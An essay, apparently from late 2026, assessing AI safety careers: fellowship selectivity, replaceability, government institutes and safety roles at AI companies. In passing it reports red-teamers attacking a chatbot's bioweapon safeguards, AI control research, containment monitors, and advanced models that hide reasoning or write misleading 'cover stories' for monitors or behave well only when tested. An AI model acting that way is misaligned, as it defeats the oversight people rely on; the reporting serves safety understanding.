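| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The other postings came mostly from small companies and organisations that are hard to classify.

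Half of the AI company jobs that 80,000 Hours lists are in information security. The share among all jobs at these companies may differ, because 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, which excludes most of the work of making models more capable. Zurek notes that very few programmes train people for information security, but was unsure how long the demand would last, since Anthropic's Mythos model can do some security work.

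The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public bodies, and a third of its postings listed software engineering. Among the other 171, about three quarters listed policy skills and only 12% listed software engineering. Government demand for technical people on this board therefore probably comes mostly from the Institute.

Leadership posts had the least overlap with what the field trains people to do. 80,000 Hours labelled 52% of the 349 leadership postings as requiring management skills and 9% as requiring research skills. It labels only the main requirements, so many of these posts may also need some technical knowledge.

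### Why fellowships reject nearly everyone

Most newcomers to technical safety research try to enter through a fellowship, typically a few months of paid research under a mentor. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026, three to four times the number of technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. But Zurek also found that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, gives a range of 1–5% for programmes like its own.

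According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and 804 reached the final stage, where mentors review the applications. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of applicants. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33%.

An acceptance rate of 3% overstates how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances are not independent, because strong candidates get several offers and weak ones get none.

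Even so, thousands of people want this work and do not get it while employers complain that they cannot hire. This is mainly because the applicants are mostly junior, while the shortage is mostly of senior people. Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It can take 15 juniors, whether 50 people apply or 5,000. Hiring one more senior researcher would let it take three more.

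Programmes also find it hard to tell which applicants will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In the three cohorts it tested, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted admission fairly well but did not predict the ratings at all. This is partly because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, most of whom had done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Even so, the result suggests that many rejected applicants would have done about as well as some of those admitted.

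Some employers make the problem worse because they would rather leave a post empty for months than risk hiring the wrong person. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and a hiring manager elsewhere regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. According to Zurek, many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for.

It is also unclear where all the fellows will go. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. Chris Clay found a similar share for several programmes in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, but warned that the analysis was quick, partly subjective and limited to people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. If 80% of this year's technical fellows went into AI safety, at least 1,600 people would enter the field in one year. The 80,000 Hours board carried only about 520 research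 postings a year. Some postings cover several hires and many jobs never reach the board, but the gap is wide. It is likely that some people do two or three fellowships, that a larger share of recent fellows than of earlier ones will end up outside the field, and that McAleese's 600 was too low.

Training programmes have started to adjust. MATS (2026) now runs three cohorts a year and has added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. *How much technical talent is there?*, a paper from March 2026, uses LinkedIn résumés and a multi-day work trial to test whether IT consultancies, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, could be a new source of engineers for safety work. If Teichman is right, experienced consultants would help most where they could work without much supervision.

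### Why a shortage is weak evidence of marginal value

Postings and interviews are only loosely related to a job's marginal value, meaning the good that one more worker would do.

A posting shows only that an employer tried to hire, so a job filled in a week counts the same as one that stayed open for a year. Some jobs appear more than once, and growing organisations post more jobs than stable ones. Many employers fill senior roles privately, so the job board probably understates the shortage of senior people that the interviews describe.

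Interviews give a better idea of how hard it is to hire, but an employer who says "we need more policy people" is describing what would help the organisation. That doesn't show whether the organisation lowers the risk of catastrophe, and an employer is not a neutral judge of that. Employers also have good reason to want more applicants, because they gain from a better pool while the people they reject bear most of the burden of applying.

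A more useful question for employers would be how much worse their second choice was than the person they hired, but neither Barnes nor Teichman reports an answer. A much-advertised job can have a low marginal value if the second choice was nearly as good, while an obscure job can have a high one if there was no acceptable second choice.

### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the post, most of those patients would have lived anyway, so the surgeon saved fewer than 100 lives by taking it.

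A full estimate of the impact of taking a job includes what the person who loses out does instead. They perhaps take a job from a third person, who then also does something else, and the estimate has to add up every step of this chain. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) argued that subtracting only what the replacement would have done in the job, which he called the "Simple Analysis", stops too early.

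Suppose METR offers a job to Ana, who would do 10 units of good a year in it. Ben, the next candidate, would do 8. What Ana adds by accepting depends on what Ben and METR would do:

| What happens | Good that Ana adds |
| --- | --- |
| METR would otherwise have hired Ben, who now leaves the field | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| METR would otherwise have hired Ben, who now does 6 units in a think-tank job. Chloe would have done 5 there, and leaves the field | 2 + 6 − 5 = 3 |
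| METR would otherwise have hired Ben, who now does 6 units in a think-tank job that would have stayed empty | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| METR would otherwise have left the job empty | 10 |

Ana is equally good at the job in every row, but her contribution varies fivefold. Taking the job also means giving up other work, so if she would otherwise have added 4 units in a government ministry, she should turn METR down in the first two cases and accept in the last two.

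The field gains a worker only if the chain ends with someone filling an empty post. If it ends with someone leaving the field, the only gain is that people are in jobs that suit them better. The earlier estimates of lives saved were based on the field gaining one worker. In the pessimistic case where an AI safety career saves 385 lives in expectation, the figure falls to 77 if the new worker displaces someone who would have done 80% as much good and who then leaves the field. That is about half as many lives as the donor who gives $25,000 a year saves.

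80,000 Hours played down replaceability in 2015 because, when someone turns down a skilled job, employers often can't find a suitable substitute and leave the job unfilled. The hiring evidence supports this for senior researchers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. If METR can fund more jobs than it can find suitable candidates for, Ana's refusal probably leaves it one person short. A senior researcher's contribution can also include the work of juniors they supervise, who might not otherwise have had a place.

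This is much less true of roles with a fixed number of places. MATS put 63 people on a waiting list in summer 2026, so one of them could take any place that was declined. Given how little applications predict, the last person to get an offer and the first on the waiting list probably differ little. Someone who only just gets a fellowship place is therefore probably quite replaceable as a fellow, though the training might lead to a job where they are less replaceable.

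A hire can also create a shortage elsewhere, for example if METR recruits a researcher from another safety organisation. People disagree about how often METR does this. One of its employees said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic replied that about half the names on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, either working on projects or looking for them.

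Nobody can trace all the effects of accepting or declining a job, but a person with an offer can usually find out about the first one. They can ask the hiring manager what would happen to the post if they declined, and whether the team has a second candidate it would be happy to hire. A manager who wants them to accept may exaggerate, but an answer like "we would reopen the search in the spring" is still better evidence about replaceability than anything in a survey of the field.

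### Harmful jobs that someone else would do anyway

People also use replaceability to defend harmful work. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, discussed a version of this defence in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014). He gave replaceability as one of four reasons to consider a lucrative but morally controversial career and donate the money. He also considered two objections, that such a career does harm and that it compromises a person's integrity.

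80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) disputes the argument that one engineer who helps make models more capable changes nothing because so many people apply to the leading AI companies. A job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so another worker probably means that more work gets done. The article adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to rely on much, and that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

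The first two replies are good, and they follow from the same arithmetic as Ana's case. If Ana would do 10 units of harm and Ben 8, she adds 2 by accepting. If Ben then fills an empty post doing similar work at another AI company, she adds far more. The reply about modelling is weaker, because the same difficulty affects beneficial jobs, where 80,000 Hours still has to guess whether the employer would have found someone else. The moral reply depends on a person's values, since someone who cares only about outcomes could accept 2 units of harm in exchange for large enough donations, while many people would refuse on principle.

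In 2015, 80,000 Hours listed ignoring direct harm as a misuse of the replaceability argument. Another common mistake is applying the argument inconsistently. Someone who says they are blameless for taking a capabilities job because many others applied should also ask whether many others are applying for the safety job they hope to get credit for. The answers can differ because the jobs need different skills, but both answers need evidence.

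Some people inside the companies make a more serious version of the argument, that their replacement would care less about safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, reported that many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught between contributing to enormous harm and leaving their places to "less conscientious people". This argument is strongest for someone who can delay a release or decide which safety tests a model must pass, because a careless successor might decide differently. It is much weaker for an engineer who speeds up training runs, since the next model arrives just as early however conscientious the engineer is.

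## Judging a government role

Government officials rarely lower the risk from AI directly. They write bills, briefings and test reports, which have an effect only if someone with more authority acts on them. The value of a government job therefore depends on how good the work is and how often it reaches a decision-maker in time and changes the decision.

### Writing laws

Congressional staff and the lawyers in each chamber's drafting office write most of the text of the bills that members introduce. Staff also choose many of the experts a member hears from.

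*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

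A staffer who understands the technology could improve details that look minor. For instance, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin around December 2028. For someone who expects transformative AI by 2030, cutting that delay to six months might matter more than adding another requirement.

Passing a bill is hard because so many people have to agree. It needs a sponsor, usually the backing of a committee chair, a majority in the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and the approval of the president, whose administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI. Bills also lapse at the end of each Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. In most years, a staffer who works on AI will probably not see any of their text become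 law.

Congressional staff can do some useful things without a majority, since a single office can question a government agency. In August 2026, for example, Congress started asking why the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Testing models

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models to see whether the safeguards hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they tried again with their own algorithm. If an attack works, the company can fix the weakness before the public gets the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports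 that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

AISI cannot block a model's release. The company developing the model has to agree to share it with the testers and then to act on what they find.

Testing is also harder for dangers that have not yet appeared. *Reflections on AISI* (2026), by AISI's former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, explains that AISI can try to break defences companies have already deployed, such as safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon. But when AISI began research on controlling AI systems that might work against their developers, no company had a defence to attack, so the researchers had to simulate defences, with one team attacking and another defending. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose.

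### Standards, purchasing and crisis advice

A standard defines adequate testing or security. Officials can write one without a new law, but companies can ignore it until a regulator or a large customer requires it. Some standards spread because they are useful. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry norm.

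International standards are harder to agree on. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to accept them. The most likely failure is that members weaken the standards until everyone can sign them.

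A government can also refuse to buy AI that has not passed certain tests. Procurement officials then have to accept higher costs, and the departments that want the product have to wait longer for it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help define what firms must be able to do before they evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that qualify. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit. Purchasing rules cover only what the government buys, so they would do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research.

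Fewer people have to agree in a crisis, when an adviser may need to convince only one minister. The adviser will fail if the minister does not already trust them or if the advice contradicts a government promise. Having access before the crisis helps. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the institute. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert from June 2026 also promises applicants "direct lines to No. 10".

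### A letter to the Prime Minister

Public records rarely show what particular officials contributed to a decision. A recent exception is the 29 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

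The next day, Burnham read two passages of the letter to a committee of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles covering human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He said the intervention had come from AISI, among other sources.

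Those other sources make the letter's effect hard to judge. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and they had discussed how worried they were. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, had published a report with many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Attackers who probably used AI had also just hit the work and pensions ministry. Burnham might well have said something similar without the letter. It probably affected the timing and wording of his statement more than its direction. So far the result is a set of principles and a committee, and no company has to do anything differently.

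As a smaller example, Irving says that officials asked him, within days of his arrival at AISI, to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He adds that AISI has much of its influence out of public view. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and an employee is more likely to notice that ministers took AISI's advice than that they would have made the same decision without it.

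### The British and American institutes

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes do similar work but were in very different condition at the end of 2026.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department |
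| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | "Tiny", with recent departures |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, before new money in October 2026 | $10 million |
| Leadership | Two directors | Acting director, who also runs the parent institute |
| Pay | About £65,000–145,000 for technical posts in 2025 | Federal scales, which mostly stop just below $200,000 |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
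| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Voluntary |
| Publication | Continuing | Stopped |

The American budget and the description "tiny" come from ABC News, which puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The gap will probably widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

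CAISSI has struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) found no stated reason in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

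Critics of that arrangement worry the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could be right. A tester's warning might be more likely to reach the president but less likely to reach anyone else, which would be worthwhile only if the president acted on it.

CAISSI also has competition as a source of advice. In October the White House gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If intelligence officials keep leading this work, a job at an intelligence agency might offer more influence than one at CAISSI.

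AISI has more money and a more receptive government, but it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House dropped the request 17 days later, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes as a softer stance on international safety work.

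Only a new law could give AISI the right to demand access. Without one, it has a reason to avoid antagonising the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. An applicant who wants to criticise companies in public should ask how freely AISI's staff can do so.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a company to fix or withdraw one. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 for enforcement to start, so there is little evidence yet of how the office will use these powers.

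The office also organised the drafting of a code of practice that shows companies how to comply. Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Experts who worked on that chapter therefore had more influence than most advisers in Washington, because they helped shape rules that most of the leading companies have accepted.

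The office's staff can investigate companies, but the Commission's leadership decides on any fine, and the company can then go to court. Almost all the leading companies outside China are American, so a large fine would probably start a trade dispute. The office might therefore do most of its good by getting information from companies that would rather avoid a fight. That work needs engineers who can tell when an answer is incomplete. McAleese counted about 50 technical staff at the office in 2025, roughly half the number AISI now reports.

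### Whether weak institutions make an expert more valuable

Most governments have little state capacity in AI: they lack the people and organisation to carry out what they decide. Some people see this as a reason to join. After several people left OpenAI, Akash wrote in *Akash's Shortform* that governments were still unsure what to do, so experts could play a real part in shaping policy. Akash would "probably" move anyone at an AI company who doubted they were making a difference into government work or communications aimed at governments. The formula for neglectedness also supports joining, because one more expert adds proportionally more to a team of 20 than to a team of 100.

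The opposing view is that experts achieve little in an institution that cannot use or keep them. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* gives evidence from the US government's 2025 cuts. About a quarter of AI-specific federal job listings had appeared since the start of 2024, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the cuts began, and easy to dismiss. The government also lost technical staff who had spent years overcoming resistance to new technology. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding this expertise has to start now, which is hard if candidates expect to lose their jobs at the next election.

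A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on each team's size and its chance of changing an important decision. Suppose CAISSI has 20 technical staff, AISI has 100, and a newcomer raises output in proportion to headcount, by 5% at CAISSI and 1% at AISI. Suppose also that CAISSI's work has a 2% chance of changing an important decision and AISI's has a 20% chance. The newcomer then adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance at CAISSI and 0.2 at AISI, so AISI is the better team to join. CAISSI would be the better choice if its chance were above 4%.

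These numbers are made up, and they give American and British decisions equal weight. The US government has much more power over the leading companies, so its decisions could easily matter three times as much, which would make the CAISI post better even at 2%.

The events of 2026 support the pessimistic view of CAISSI more than the optimistic one. If a shortage of experts were enough to make each one influential, CAISSI's few staff should have had more visible influence than AISI's many. Instead, CAISSI lost two directors and stopped publishing, while the Prime Minister read out a letter from AISI's directors. This is weak evidence, because CAISSI's staff might have changed decisions that nobody has reported. A small team with a director, a budget and a minister who wants its advice is probably an excellent place to work, but in late 2026 CAISSI seemed to lack all three.

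That could change within months, and people already in government would benefit most. But someone who joins in the hope of such a change is betting on politics, and should check whether they would still have the job when it came.

### Irving's argument about leadership posts

Irving's case for government depends more on how many people already do similar work than on how capable the institution is. Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026, after Irving had left AISI and co-founded Resolution, an alignment research non-profit. Irving argued that alignment researchers at AI companies face diminishing returns and should move to government or non-profits. By this reasoning, someone may do more good in a leadership post that only one person can hold than in one of many equal posts at a company.

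Irving gives part of the explanation in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company. He now calls this "a bad take". Company safety teams, he writes, tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of their particular advantages and partly because of culture and groupthink. One more researcher there mostly adds effort to strategies that already have plenty, whereas a research director elsewhere can direct a whole team to a neglected one. In an earlier essay, *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he moved mainly because coordination between AI developers, governments and others is important and short of resources.

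Suppose a director makes a team of 30 people 10% more productive than the next candidate would have. That adds the work of three people. A company researcher who is 20% better than the next candidate adds a fifth of one person's work, so the director adds 15 times as much. But these gains depend on how good the next candidate is. Even a unique post can have three excellent applicants, in which case whoever gets it adds little. Few people can lead safety research, so a large gap between candidates is plausible, but an applicant should find out who else is being considered.

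Irving also has a stake in the answer. He was encouraging people to apply to AISI when he left, and his new organisation needs researchers. But he has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a government, so he knows the alternatives better than most. His argument is weak for people who will not be offered a leadership post anywhere. For them, he makes a separate, more modest claim that few places offer someone early in their career both a public mission and advanced safety research under good mentors. The same reasoning would also favour unusual posts at companies, such as those that involve helping decide whether to release a model.

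### Pay, entry routes and eligibility

AISI pays less than the private sector, although its technical staff earn far more than ordinary civil servants. Its adverts in 2025 offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. In the United States, Axios reported in 2023 that a federal chief AI officer could earn at most $212,100, against a median of around $300,000 for the same title in the private sector. AI companies and some non-profits pay much more than that. A person who would have donated the difference should count the lost donations as a cost. GiveWell estimates that it costs about $5,000 to save a life, so giving up $100,000 a year in donations could mean 20 fewer lives saved each year.

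People enter government at different points:

- **Congress.** Fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, usually for about a year, and cover their pay. Others start as junior staff and work up.
- **US agencies.** Candidates apply through the federal jobs site or come in on a fellowship. Newcomers start on probation, and the 2025 cuts showed what that can mean.
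- **AISI.** It advertises directly to researchers and engineers, and many of its staff come from companies, universities and non-profits.
- **The EU AI Office.** It has hired many technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, through calls that may open only occasionally.

Fellowships have a political drawback, and fellows should expect colleagues to ask who pays them. Politico reported in 2023 that Coefficient Giving was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics accused the funder of steering policy towards long-term dangers and away from present harms.

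Citizenship requirements rule out many of these jobs for otherwise qualified applicants. US agencies mostly hire citizens, though congressional offices can employ some permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. The Commission normally requires citizenship of an EU country, which helps explain why employers told Barnes they struggled to find Europeans who knew about AI. AISI has been more flexible and has used its adverts to encourage people of any nationality to apply.

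Security clearance can also be an obstacle. The US government gives clearances almost exclusively to citizens, and investigators look at foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The process can take many months. AISI has preferred candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, for which the British government usually expects about three years' residence. Someone without a clearance might get the job but be excluded from important meetings, particularly if the intelligence agencies take over more of AI policy.

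### What federal AI leaders do afterwards

A government job can build career capital even if it changes no decisions, but there is little evidence on this. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 people who had held the top AI post in a federal agency and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and rarely redirected them.

This is not surprising, because agencies often gave the title to people who were already senior. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, gave it to its chief financial officer. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a 25-year-old researcher, for whom two years in government could matter much more. It does suggest that a mid-career official should not count on the title to lead to a job in AI safety. The study also covered only 27 people and had no comparison group, so it cannot show what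 would have happened to them without the job.

Some officials move into the AI industry. Beaty (2026) keeps a list of them, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, for the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. These officials can bring knowledge of government to companies. But an official who hopes for a company job might hesitate to recommend rules that the company dislikes. Someone who wants to keep both options open should decide in advance what they would do in that situation.

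### Questions to ask about a post

A candidate can find out much of what matters by talking to the hiring manager and to someone who recently left the team.

- Which decision did this team last change, and what would have happened without it? A team that can only list reports and meetings may have little influence.
- Who reads the work, and who can stop it from going further? The answer should include a name or a job title.
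- Can the team demand information or models, or does it have to ask? If it has to ask, what happened the last time a company refused?
- Can staff publish their findings, or tell legislators about them, if ministers disagree?
- Has the team had the same director and budget for the past year, and would both survive a change of government?
- What would happen to the post if the candidate declined?
- Does the candidate have the citizenship and residence for the clearance they will need, and can they start useful work before it arrives?
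- When could the work first affect a decision? A staffer on a bill that takes two years to pass and 18 months to start needs AI to leave them at least that long.

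## Judging a safety role inside an AI company

Safety staff at an AI company already have access to its models, while government testers have to ask for it. Some of these staff also work closely with the people who decide which models to train and when to release them. But they work for a business that is building the technology they worry about, and they may help it build faster. 80,000 Hours sums up its advice on these jobs as "it's complicated".

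### Four kinds of job

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that a certain kind of training data makes a model lie less. Users won't notice any difference until the team training the next model adopts the method. That team will want to know how much computing power it takes and whether it makes the model worse at anything else. If the researcher can publish, other companies may adopt it too.

Staff who put safety methods into products have a shorter path to affecting a model. They write the tests a model must pass, train the filters that catch dangerous requests, and build the monitors that watch the model work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.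 An engineer on such a team could plausibly see their work affect a model within weeks. But Teichman found that companies give many of these jobs to engineers they already employ.

Security staff, who used to worry mainly about outsiders stealing a model, now also have to stop the model from getting out. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Few other employees have that authority. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. That is probably right about preventing theft, but the benefit of containment is less clear, because a company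 that trusts its containment can go on to train something more dangerous.

Policy staff affect models through the company's rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, a model that crosses a "High" danger threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Someone who helps set a threshold can therefore affect every later model, as long as the leaders accept the threshold.

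Rules written at one AI company can spread to others. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones the following year. But companies can also weaken their own rules. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Other policy staff lobby governments, which 80,000 Hours sees as a conflict of interest because they are shaping the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

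Control over releases also matters less than it used to. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. A policy job is worth more if its rules cover training and internal use as well as releases.

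### Access to models, computing power and decisions

The best argument for joining is access to unreleased models, and it has become stronger. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outside researcher who can study only public models may be working on a problem that the companies ran into months ago and have since seen get worse.

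Safety work can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors. A non-profit could design a monitor that uses less computing power, but only the company can test it on everything its strongest models do.

Influence over decisions was the main attraction for Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that influencing the design of models before release was an enormous opportunity. Carlini had also considered founding a security non-profit or applying for a university post. Either would have meant committing for two or three years to avoid wasting other people's money and time, whereas Carlini could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly. This advantage of company jobs gets little attention, and it applies only to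 people who would actually leave.

Joe Carlsmith made a more ambivalent case in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help write Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its model should behave and why. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance. A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models and publish what it finds, and governments may take it more seriously when it asks for regulation. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the actual one, but he saw a weakness in that comparison. Without Anthropic, its staff would be doing other things, and some might be doing good safety work. He was also wary of any case for joining that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

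Carlsmith did not think he had to settle whether Anthropic does more good than harm. A new employee normally adds to whatever their employer is already doing, so working at a harmful company is a bad default. But he knew people doing safety work at institutions he thought worse than Anthropic and believed they were right to be there.

Carlsmith was not sure that joining Anthropic was the right decision, and he accepted several objections to it. Most of the danger may come from models that ignore their constitution, in which case a better constitution would not help much. Anthropic may also employ too many of the field's safety researchers already, which encourages groupthink and makes the field more vulnerable if the company goes wrong. This second objection is close to Irving's argument about diminishing returns, and Carlsmith's only answer was that he thought his particular job was better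 done at Anthropic. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence.

This makes Carlsmith more credible than a recruiter. But his case depends heavily on an unusual match between a philosopher and a job that hardly anyone else has tried to do, so someone with an offer to join a team of 40 engineers needs a different argument.

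### Whether alignment training changes how models behave

Some evidence suggests that safety research at a company can change how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. After researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. These results are encouraging for Carlsmith's job, since they suggest that what people write in the constitution can affect what the model does.

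They also tried training the model directly on cases like those in the test. It scored higher on the test but did no better on separate audits. A safety employee could easily get a result like this and be praised for it, even though the model was still about as dangerous as before.

Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account of what often happens is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over to new situations.

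Neither finding provides much evidence about models smarter than the people testing them. The experiments used older models, and a model that detects it is being tested could behave well for that reason alone. Someone joining a research team should probably expect most of the team's methods to work less well than they first appear. A job finding out which methods fail might therefore be worth more than one inventing new methods.

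### How much a safety employee speeds up AI

The main objection to working at an AI company is that it speeds up the development of dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of most jobs there, including those in sales and recruitment, and suggests avoiding any job where speeding up progress is a primary effect. Safety work can also speed up progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of alignment research. It made models easier to control but also made them much better products.

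As a rough calculation, suppose that each month of preparation lost raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A researcher whose safety work cuts the risk by 1 in 76,000, as in the earlier example, would cancel that benefit by bringing transformative AI forward by about ten hours.

According to Olson, four leading companies have more than 11,000 staff between them. If those companies determine how fast AI advances, and a safety researcher speeds them up as much as an average employee does, three years of work brings the date forward by about two and a half hours. That cancels a quarter of the job's benefit. But if losing a month raises the risk by half a percentage point, the job does slightly more harm than good.

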